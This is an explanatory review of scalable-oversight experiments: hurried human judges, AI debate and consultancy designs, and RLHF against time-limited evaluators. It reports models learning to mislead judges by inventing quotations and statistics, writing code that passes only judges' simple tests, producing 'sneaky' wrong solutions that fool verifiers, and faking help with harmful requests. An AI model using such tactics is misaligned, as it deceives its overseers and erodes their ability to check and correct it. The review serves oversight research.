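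These counts also make it less clear how much the time limit shortened conversations. They imply that judges sent an average of about 4.8 messages on MMLU and 4.5 on QuALITY, a much smaller difference than between 10.9 and 6.3 turns. Recchia and colleagues counted only the human side, and their QuALITY figure may include the opening message containing the story, which would leave about 3.5 messages from the judge. Even with that adjustment, the two sets of figures do not match exactly. The difference in resets is stronger evidence that the judges behaved differently.

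The MMLU result does not require any skill at spotting the model's errors, because judges could get a similar score by deferring to the model whenever they do not know the answer. Suppose a judge knows some of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. To score 57.2 per cent, the judge must know about 43 per cent of the answers and guess a quarter of the other 57 per cent correctly. If the judge instead copies the model on the questions they would have guessed, and the model gets 57.2 per cent of those right, the judge's score rises to 75.6 per cent. The assisted judges actually averaged 75.4 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because the model would probably do worse than usual on questions that people find hard, and people do not always realise which answers they know.

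The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72 per cent if the model performs as it did when asked directly, and 77 per cent if it performs at its best. The actual average was 76.8 per cent, so the scores alone do not rule out that judges deferred to the model here either. The judges' notes about quotations and the large gain from voting are better evidence that judges checked what the model told them. Four people who copied the same model would mostly repeat the same mistakes, and a vote would correct few of them.

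Question difficulty could also explain why judges were less accurate in longer conversations on MMLU, since people ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong. This pattern fits judges deferring to the assistant when unsure, but it would also appear if they questioned the assistant skilfully on every hard question and still sometimes failed. It does not mean that asking more questions made the judges less accurate. The statistical tests may also overstate the evidence, since they seem to treat about 400 conversations as independent even though four people held them about the same 100 questions.

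Whether the judges checked or deferred affects how well the result will hold up as models improve. Deference helps only while people know things the model does not. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink, so their experiments used specialist questions that participants probably could not answer. Checking a quotation requires the source and enough time to find the passage, so it could remain useful with a stronger model, provided the answer still depends on something a person can look up and understand.

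### Results with newer models

Later studies have mostly followed the MMLU half of the experiment. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) recruited 650 people online for its main study. They answered MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. As in the earlier experiment, participants had to put the question to the model in their own way.

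People improved on GPT-4o, the stronger model, less often than on Llama. On the mathematics questions, participants with GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Over all subjects, adding a person to GPT-4o lowered accuracy on 57 per cent of the questions and raised it on 15 per cent. With Llama, it lowered accuracy on 39 per cent and raised it on 44 per cent. When participants first tried a question alone and then got help from a model, they corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers and changed 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. A model can therefore help a person a great deal even when the two together are less accurate than the model alone.

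Much of the loss came from the questions people asked. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the participant the correct answer in only 36 per cent of them. Often the participant had left out something essential or asked about something slightly different. Hurried judges might be more prone to this, since they have less time to type and rephrase. ChatBench did not test whether they are, because its participants worked without a five-minute limit.

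Research on other kinds of decision has found a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them with older systems. When the human was better at the task than the AI system, the two together beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the system alone. Bowman and colleagues' result for QuALITY is an exception, since their model was well ahead of the hurried judges, yet the judges using it did better than the model alone. Being able to check the story may explain this, but nobody seems to have repeated the five-minute experiment with a newer model.

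The researchers turned to other designs. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described debates with a hidden-text design. It also called for harder questions, on which "smart, careful, well-resourced judges" would still need help, and proposed using GPQA's science questions.

People can be right about things that a stronger model gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and models on 3,957 items from six areas relevant to safety. The AI alone was right on 65.3 per cent of them, and a group of unassisted people was right on another 12.7 per cent that the AI got wrong. A perfect method of choosing between the two would therefore have reached 78.0 per cent. None of the methods in the study achieved this gain consistently, and people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors.

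## Training a model against hurried evaluators

In the experiments described so far, such as Bowman and colleagues', the judges' mistakes had no effect on the AI system. In RLHF, the model learns from those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers under a time limit, before and after RLHF. The judges approved more of the answers after training, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. Other researchers have since found serious faults in half of the experiment.

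### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

One half of the study used QuALITY questions with two options, as in the debate studies. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The judge saw the argument and the whole story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. People usually need five to ten times that long to read these stories. The 35 judges were freelancers and native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students.

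The other half used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The problems have an average of 34 tests each, which are inputs with known correct outputs. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. The researchers started with 45 story judges and 20 programmers, then dropped those who cheated, were careless or tended to agree with whatever the model wrote.

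These judges did not supply the feedback for training, which would have taken far too many verdicts. Wen and colleagues used three automatic rewards instead:

- The task-specific reward for stories came from a model that imitated the judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Those judges had no time limit, but they could not read the story.
- The general reward for stories came from a model that imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.
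- The reward for programs was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

Only the programming reward was based on the testing habits of the people who would later judge the model. In a pilot study, these judges wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two judges' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between a program's true correctness and the judges' verdicts (0.49).

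The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B for the stories and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. Judges saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in judges' approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
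| Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's true accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces figures showing that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its mistakes did not become more convincing merely because they fell on harder questions. Most judges did worse with the trained model, including 71 and 76 per cent of those who judged the stories and nine of the ten programmers.

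Judges gave their confidence that an output was correct, and anything up to 50 per cent counted as rejection. A judge who was unsure about a correct answer was therefore marked wrong, which makes the 58.5 per cent error rate look worse than it is. The payments also discouraged caution. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked earned $2 for saying so, but an average of $5 for claiming certainty either way. The payments were the same for both versions of the model, so they cannot easily explain the rise in errors, but they may have inflated all the error rates for programs.

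### How errors move out of sight

The programming task shows the mechanism most clearly:

1. A judge with ten minutes tries a few simple inputs and looks for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list.
2. The reward pays for passing simple tests. A program that fails them earns nothing, while a program that passes them and fails all the others earns as much as a correct one.
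3. Training therefore makes failures on simple inputs rarer. It puts no pressure on failures elsewhere.
4. The judge writes new tests, but they are of the same simple kind. The program passes, and the judge approves it.

In one problem, customers queue for film tickets that cost 25 roubles each. Every customer has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the clerk starts with no change. The program must work out whether the clerk can serve everyone in order. Before training, the model wrote a program that checked the notes of the two previous customers, even when there were not yet two. A judge spotted the faulty line of code and rejected the program. The trained model's program was also wrong but contained no such line, so the judge wrote five tests, all of which the program passed.

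The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so judges depended more on their own tests. In another case, a program passed all four of a judge's tests and the judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 per cent of the tests in APPS.

On the stories, training rewarded arguments that looked well supported. One question about an article on open-access publishing asked what redirecting funds could do, and the model wrongly answered that publishers would get more money. Before training, it defended this answer with vague general reasoning. Afterwards, it produced what looked like quotations from the article, with figures for how many billions open access would add to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues report that it had made up this evidence. The judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate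 that the answer is correct." Even if the figures had been real, benefits to a national economy would not show that publishers gained anything.

### Would more time have helped?

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so they could not measure how much haste contributed. The limits do seem to have constrained the judges. Story judges used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers averaged 540 of their 600 seconds with the original model and 558 with the trained one. The programmers also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model, but still made more mistakes when judging it.

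The effect depended on the reward as well as on the judges' haste. When the researchers instead rewarded models for choosing the correct option or passing every test, accuracy rose, and the share of wrong outputs that judges approved rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the stories, this smaller rise in approvals is partly because the reward did not encourage good arguments, and judges often found the model's explanations too weak to decide either way.

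For the stories, more time would probably have removed much of the effect. Judges can expose an invented quotation by searching the story for it, but a misleading selection of real passages is harder to catch in three minutes. In one story, the trained model used such passages to argue that the Belphins, who govern Earth, were an alien race, when the correct answer was that they were robots. Someone who had read the whole story could object much more easily. Judges with more time would probably still do worse than QuALITY's unhurried readers, who weren't shown a persuasive argument for the wrong option.

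Extra time would help judges evaluate the programs only if they used it to test other kinds of input. A judge with an hour could still write 20 more simple tests and see the program pass them all.

Results are also mixed for people who use language models while assessing sources. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time generally evaluated sources better than people without it. But among those with enough time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0 per cent on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3 per cent for people without a model. The difference was modest and the paper advises caution about it, but extra time evidently did not make people with a model more sceptical.

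A direct test would train one model on hurried verdicts and another on unhurried ones. *RLHS* (2025) comes closest. It trained versions of Llama-3-8b to advise shoppers, one on feedback given immediately after the conversation and the other on feedback that took some account of later events. The evaluators therefore differed in what they knew rather than in how much time they had. Knowing about later events matters for errors that no amount of rereading would reveal. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a small study of eight people and 182 conversations, users sometimes revised their ratings only after trying a model's advice, such as a recipe.

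### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. Neither reward model received the story as input when scoring an argument, so its score could reflect whether the argument sounded convincing but not whether it was true.

The model in training saw very little of the story either, because the code cut the text off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the stories average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and it judged the text insufficient in more than 86 per cent of cases. When they reran the original training, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. It could then earn more reward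 only by arguing better for what was essentially a guess.

They then corrected the setup for the general reward by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to 50. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

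Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. In the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they argue that people with limited time cannot check a long text for every answer, so a reward model without the text imitates realistic supervision. They compare this setup to debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the story. They add that many companies also have to shorten texts during training. The team also says it never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive people.

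Chandna and colleagues object that judges in those earlier experiments had other help, such as an opposing debater or software that marked which quotations were genuine. They also complain that the paper never mentions the missing text. An appendix table does list what the reward models received, and the story is not on it, but a reader could easily overlook this.

The reply is more convincing as a reason to withhold the story from the reward model than from the model in training. Even so, a reward model without the story is too extreme a stand-in for a hurried judge. Someone with three minutes can still look up a quotation, and training against a reward model that never checks them leaves invented quotations unpenalized. An overseer's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the system being overseen. Hiding it reversed the usual oversight gap, because the judges had the whole story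 and the model had only the first tenth.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study for the rerun, so it is unclear how often judges would approve the model's remaining mistakes. These make up 28 per cent of its answers and could be as persuasive as the mistakes in the original study, where judges approved 46.7 per cent of wrong answers before training and 70.2 per cent afterwards. If the same rates applied, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall, from about 24 to 20 per cent. Training would then have made the model more useful overall, even though its mistakes were harder to catch.

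The programming half has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The weaknesses of this half are that it had few judges, so the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and that the researchers designed the reward by hand. It shows that a model trained on a good imitation of people's checks can get more errors past them, but not how often ordinary RLHF does this.

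Nobody seems to have repeated the human study with a newer model or a longer time limit. *The Policy Cliff* uses the original result to support a theory of how small flaws in a reward can cause abrupt changes in a model's behaviour, but adds no measurements of human judges. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a related behaviour in newer models, faking help with harmful requests. It compared six model versions from before and after preference training and found no evidence that this training increased faking, but the sample was small and the comparison did not involve human approval.

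### Solutions that fool a smaller model

In a separate experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, then gave paid contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). The contractors had all the information they needed, because everything required to check a solution was in the problem and the solution itself.

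When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and they became confusing rather than persuasive, eventually almost unreadable. Hurried people can therefore lose the ability to check a model even when the reward contains no human error to exploit.

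Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model, the verifier, and repeated two steps over several rounds:

1. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the larger model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for incorrect ones that did.

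The contractors took no part in this training, but over its rounds they became better at judging helpful solutions and worse at judging sneaky ones, whose flaws had become subtler. The researchers warn that the result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it is right, errors that get past a weak model also tend to get past a hurried person. Wen and colleagues reported a similar transfer from their automatic rewards to their judges.

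The verifier, unlike the contractors, learned from the tricks used against it. In later rounds, new models trained to fool it generally needed more training to succeed. Wen and colleagues did not update their rewards during training, so the model could keep exploiting any weakness it found. A developer who kept collecting new human verdicts could fix some of these weaknesses if the judges, or someone checking their work, eventually noticed the errors.

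### Fixed answers and trained models

A test with a fixed set of answers measures how often hurried people misjudge those answers, but not how often they will make mistakes once a model has been trained on similar judgements. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, such a test would have suggested that judges approve about 30 per cent of wrong programs, but after the model was trained, they approved 48 per cent. People who oversee advanced AI systems would face this problem whenever their approval affects training, so an experiment with a trained model is closer to the situation that safety researchers fear.

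The time limit still determines which errors the model can exploit. In APPS, every wrong program failed at least one test that people with enough time had written, so a judge who thought of that test could have caught the error. A system that understood programming better than any of its overseers might make errors that none of them would think to test for.

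## Hiding the text or weakening the judge instead

In the autumn of 2022, Michael and colleagues at New York University began piloting debates without a time limit. Judges in their timed debates had been able to skim the story instead of relying on the arguments, so the researchers hid it from the new judges, who had unlimited time but saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. They argued that this was also closer to judging a debate between systems that know much more than the judge.

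Other researchers have since used a weaker language model as the judge and let it see the whole text. Debate has usually helped when the text was hidden, but results with these weaker judges have been mixed.

### A story the judge never sees

In Michael and colleagues' study, the judge began each debate by reading the question and its two possible answers and stating how likely each was to be right. Two debaters who had read the story then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. On each turn, the judge could ask questions and had to update the probabilities, which the debaters could see.

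Debaters could write 750 characters per turn and quote up to 250 characters of the story. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine, although a debater could still choose misleading ones. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most 1.8 per cent of an average story per round. In the consultancy condition, the single adviser had the combined allowance of both debaters.

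The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. In half of the conditions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

### Paying for another round

Without any limit, the debaters could eventually have quoted the whole story. Michael and colleagues prevented this by charging judges for each extra round. The judge's score was

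score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who reports 50 per cent at once gets −1, and one who gives the correct answer only 5 per cent gets −4.32. Judges maximise their average score by reporting what they really believe.

Suppose a judge is 70 per cent sure of answer A. If that confidence is justified, stopping now gives an expected score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or −0.88. The judge expects the next round to produce either a convincing quotation, which would raise the probability of A to 90 per cent, or a good rebuttal, which would lower it to 40 per cent. The chance of the quotation must be 60 per cent, because 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. The expected score is −0.47 after the quotation and −0.97 after the rebuttal, which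 gives a weighted average of −0.67. Subtracting the 0.05 penalty gives −0.72, which is better than −0.88, so the judge should continue.

If the next round would only move the judge to 75 or 65 per cent, with equal chances, the expected score is −0.87 before the charge and −0.92 after it, so the judge should stop. For a judge at 70 per cent, the expected gain from a round covers the charge if the round is likely to move the probability by about 12 points in either direction. A judge who is already 99.5 per cent sure should always stop, because even certainty would raise the expected score by less than 0.05.

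A time limit stops every judge at the same moment, including one who is about to find the decisive passage. A score penalty for continuing lets judges take longer on questions where they expect to learn more. But Michael and colleagues penalized rounds rather than minutes, so a judge could reread the debate for as long as they liked without losing points. The scores also affected only a leaderboard, since judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored.

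Some judges ended debates too early. Of the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong verdict, a quarter had stopped after one round. In another 8 per cent, the judge had just switched answers and ended the debate before anyone could reply. Judges were also overconfident at the top of the scale. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95 per cent, they were right 88 per cent of the time. A wrong verdict at 95 per cent carries the same penalty as 86 extra rounds.

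### Skilled debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies:

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter and revealed an average of 3.5 per cent of the story, compared with 5.8 per cent in consultancies. Each round of human debate gave the judge an average of about 0.09 bits of information, measured on the same scale as the score, which was more than the 0.05 points deducted per round. A round of human consultancy gave only 0.01. Judges in every condition except human debate would have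 scored better by reporting 50 per cent and leaving immediately.

In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In nearly half of the debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked helpful evidence. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to correct this problem, but they expect better consultants to make the decisive evidence even harder for judges to get.

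When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent if it argued for the correct one. Its difficulty deceiving judges probably explains why its consultancies gave better results than human ones. When it acted as a debater, 35 per cent of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters.

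Michael and colleagues selected their questions more strictly than QuALITY does. They used only HARD questions about Gutenberg stories that every untimed reader had answered correctly, whereas QuALITY requires only a majority. They also dropped questions that readers thought a sentence or two could settle. Even so, the debaters later rated the answer marked correct as arguable or wrong in about 13 per cent of debates. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5 per cent.

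### Model debaters and outside judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) repeated the hidden-text design with language models as debaters and tested both human and model judges. It again required that every unhurried reader had answered each question correctly. Debates had three rounds. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions, and a second copy that could not see the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

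Twenty-one people, selected for their explanations and their agreement with one another, made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They received no feedback on whether they were right.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60 per cent figure for people without help comes from a different set of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable. GPT-4-Turbo was 92.5 per cent accurate as a judge when it had the whole story, so debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap between judging without the text and judging with it.

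The researchers also varied how persuasive the debaters were. As debaters got better at winning, model judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending the correct answer than the wrong one. With a single consultant, model judges became less accurate as the consultant grew more persuasive. In a smaller experiment, human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

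In another test, model judges did worst with arguments alone, better with arguments and quotations, and best with quotations alone. Similarly, in the timed debates, highlighted snippets helped and written arguments added nothing further. This suggests that when the text is hidden from judges, much of debate's success comes from finding evidence and showing it to them.

### When the judge can see everything

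The researchers hid the text partly because their earlier attempts without hidden information had failed. When GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged, debate did not improve Claude 2's answers on tests such as MMLU. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse than simpler methods on nine of ten tests. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

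Researchers who favor hiding the text over weakening the judge give three reasons. A judge who can see everything may ignore the debaters and solve the problem alone. A long story also contains enough material to make a wrong answer look plausible, whereas a model told to defend a false answer in mathematics often concedes. And if the gap comes from hidden information, the judge can be the strongest model available, which is better at weighing arguments.

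These are good reasons for an experimenter who wants to see debate work, but they also mean the design favours debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared tasks with and without a hidden article, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Three tasks, including QuALITY, had a hidden article. Five other text-only tasks, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, did not.

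The table compares judges who read a debate with the same judges answering alone and, in the hidden-article tasks, without the article:

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden, text-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

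GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges, because Gemma seems to have been too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, debate's advantage shrank to little or nothing when the judge could see everything. The ninth task, which combined text and images, also showed no clear difference (p = 0.11). Whenever there was an article to read, every judge did best by just reading it.

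Debate still beat assigned consultancy on the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants who chose the answer they thought was right. Judges believed these consultants most of the time, including when the consultants were wrong. When a second debater opposed the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the mistakes but also rejected more correct answers.

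Hiding an article from judges does not test how well they reason about the debaters' arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had failed to use the point.

### Critics of code and puzzles

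Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* returned to judges who can see everything, with newer models and a different form of debate. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then decided whether to agree. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and both sides' statements and had to say whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it judged to be false, which makes this a fairer comparison than assigned consultancy.

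The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Programs can check the answers to both. The researchers measured judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Gain from adding a critic |
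|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |

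The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions, and the researchers consider this the safer estimate. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The difference in solving ability does not predict these results. The first and third pairs have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, yet debate helped only the first.

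The judges also treated the critic differently. In a sample of correct verdicts, judges in the successful pairs had nearly always checked the solution themselves. The smaller gpt-oss model had done so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, when it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the effects of the two conditions cannot be separated because they always occurred together. Still, the result is a reason to measure the gap on judging as well as on solving.

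A single statement from the critic helped as much as a full debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found no clear difference between one round and three. Human judges may benefit from more rounds, since some of Michael and colleagues' judges made mistakes because they stopped too early.

### Advisers who may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject hidden information as a stand-in for lower ability. They point out that a clever enough lie can mislead even a judge who has the relevant knowledge. They tested weaker model judges on three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA. With standard debate, the judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time.

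Their alternative starts with two stronger models that disagree. Each looks for the point on which the disagreement depends, reads the other's evidence and may adopt the other's answer. If they come to agree, the exchange ends and the judge reviews the result. Otherwise the judge chooses between their answers. This method raised accuracy to 62.1 per cent.

Much of that gain may require little judgement from the judge. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, the judge almost always accepts an answer the advisers agree on, so accuracy depends mainly on whether the advisers settle on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably. The method is therefore promising for helping a weak judge use competent, cooperative models, but the experiment does not test whether the judge could catch models that agreed on a lie.

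### Why the timed debates may have failed

The timed debates found no benefit from arguments, while debate beat consultancy in both hidden-text studies with human judges. The gap was only one of many differences between them:

| | Timed debates | Michael and colleagues | *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge saw | Whole story, for 90 seconds or five minutes | Arguments and quotations | Arguments and quotations |
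| Debaters | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters, or GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 16 drafts |
| Length | One or two turns | As long as the judge wanted | Three rounds |
| Judge could ask questions | No | Yes | In some conditions |
| Judges | Crowdworkers, then selected freelancers | Debaters and researchers, ranked on a leaderboard | Selected annotators |
| Main comparison | The same task without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy, or no help |

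Of these differences, letting the judge ask questions is an unlikely explanation, because in the 2024 study people were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. However, those debaters were models, and human debaters might have answered more usefully.

Debaters' skill probably matters. When Michael and colleagues kept the story hidden but replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate no longer beat consultancy, so hiding the text was not enough to make debate succeed. Part of the change came from consultancy, though, because GPT-4 was also less convincing than the humans when it lied.

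Motivation is harder to assess. A crowdworker earning cents per question has less reason to follow a complicated argument than a debate team member who cares about a leaderboard. Michael and colleagues' judges also learned the correct answer after every session, and they knew from their own debates how people defend false answers. But the freelancers in the two-turn timed study were carefully selected too, and arguments did not help them either.

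The studies may appear to conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The timed studies asked whether arguments helped judges who already had the story and usually the snippets. Michael and colleagues compared debate with a consultant who lied half the time, and had no group of judges who saw only the quotations. The 2024 researchers did test quotations alone, on model judges, and found that adding arguments lowered accuracy. Both kinds of study may therefore have found that quotations help and that arguments add little.

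Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them. An experimenter could use the same debaters, judges and questions, but show half of the judges the story for 90 seconds and hide it from the rest. If some judges in each half saw only the quotations, the experiment would also show what the arguments contributed.

### What hidden text and weak judges imitate

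Hiding the text imitates an overseer who cannot look at what the system knows. More time doesn't help such a judge, so in that way the gap resembles a qualitative one. But the judge can still reason normally, and a person given the story could settle the question alone within an hour. The missing knowledge also comes in pieces that anyone can understand, and a few quoted sentences were usually enough. In that situation, the theory of debate lets a judge check very little. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a system that understands a subject through thousands of examples might have no such sentences to quote.

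The guaranteed quotations also make the judge's task easier. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the real one could not disprove it. Software can guarantee that a sentence appears in a document, but not that a scientific claim is true. Kenton and colleagues doubt that overseers of much stronger systems would have an equivalent guarantee.

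Using a weaker model as the judge comes closer to a real difference in ability. Such a judge can see the whole proof and still fail to follow it, as the logic puzzles showed. However, some of its weaknesses are specific to language models. In the 2024 study, model judges favoured longer arguments, and their verdicts often depended on which answer came first. They were overconfident, while people judging the same debates were underconfident. Model judges also rated one of the two weaker debaters far above the other, but people were about equally accurate with both.

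Training may also make a model fail as a judge for a different reason than a less expert person would. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which would leave them with little practice at judging debates.

Carro and colleagues made the most direct comparison of human and model judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. No text was hidden from the judges. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy by 16 points, while consultancy left it about the same. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.068).

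This comparison is less clear than it looks, because the people began at 41.3 per cent accuracy and these two models at about 85, so the people had much more room to improve and the models had more room to get worse. A debate that only made people doubt their mistaken beliefs and left them guessing would also have raised their accuracy to about 50 per cent, roughly half of the improvement. To find out whether people and models judge differently, an experimenter would have to give the same debates to people and models that start out equally accurate.

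## What happens when the time allowed is varied

If time limits stand in for the oversight gap, a longer limit should narrow the gap, and judges' accuracy should rise steadily. An experiment with only one limit can't test this. Parrish and colleagues tried three limits in the pilot for their single-turn debates and found almost no difference between them.

### Sixty, 90 and 120 seconds

The pilot took place while the freelance writers were still producing their arguments. A pool of 55 crowdworkers judged the questions, with five verdicts on each, under the same three conditions as in the main study. The time limit changed between rounds:

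- In the first round, every question had a limit of 60 seconds.
- In the second, half of the questions had 90 seconds, because several workers had said they could not finish reading the arguments.
- In the third, half had 90 seconds and half had 120.

Accuracy rose very slightly when the limit went from 60 to 90 seconds. Parrish and colleagues write that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made "virtually no difference", and that workers tended to be slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. Longer limits helped most when workers had only the story, because they had to find the relevant passage themselves. Workers with arguments gained less, although they were the ones who had complained.

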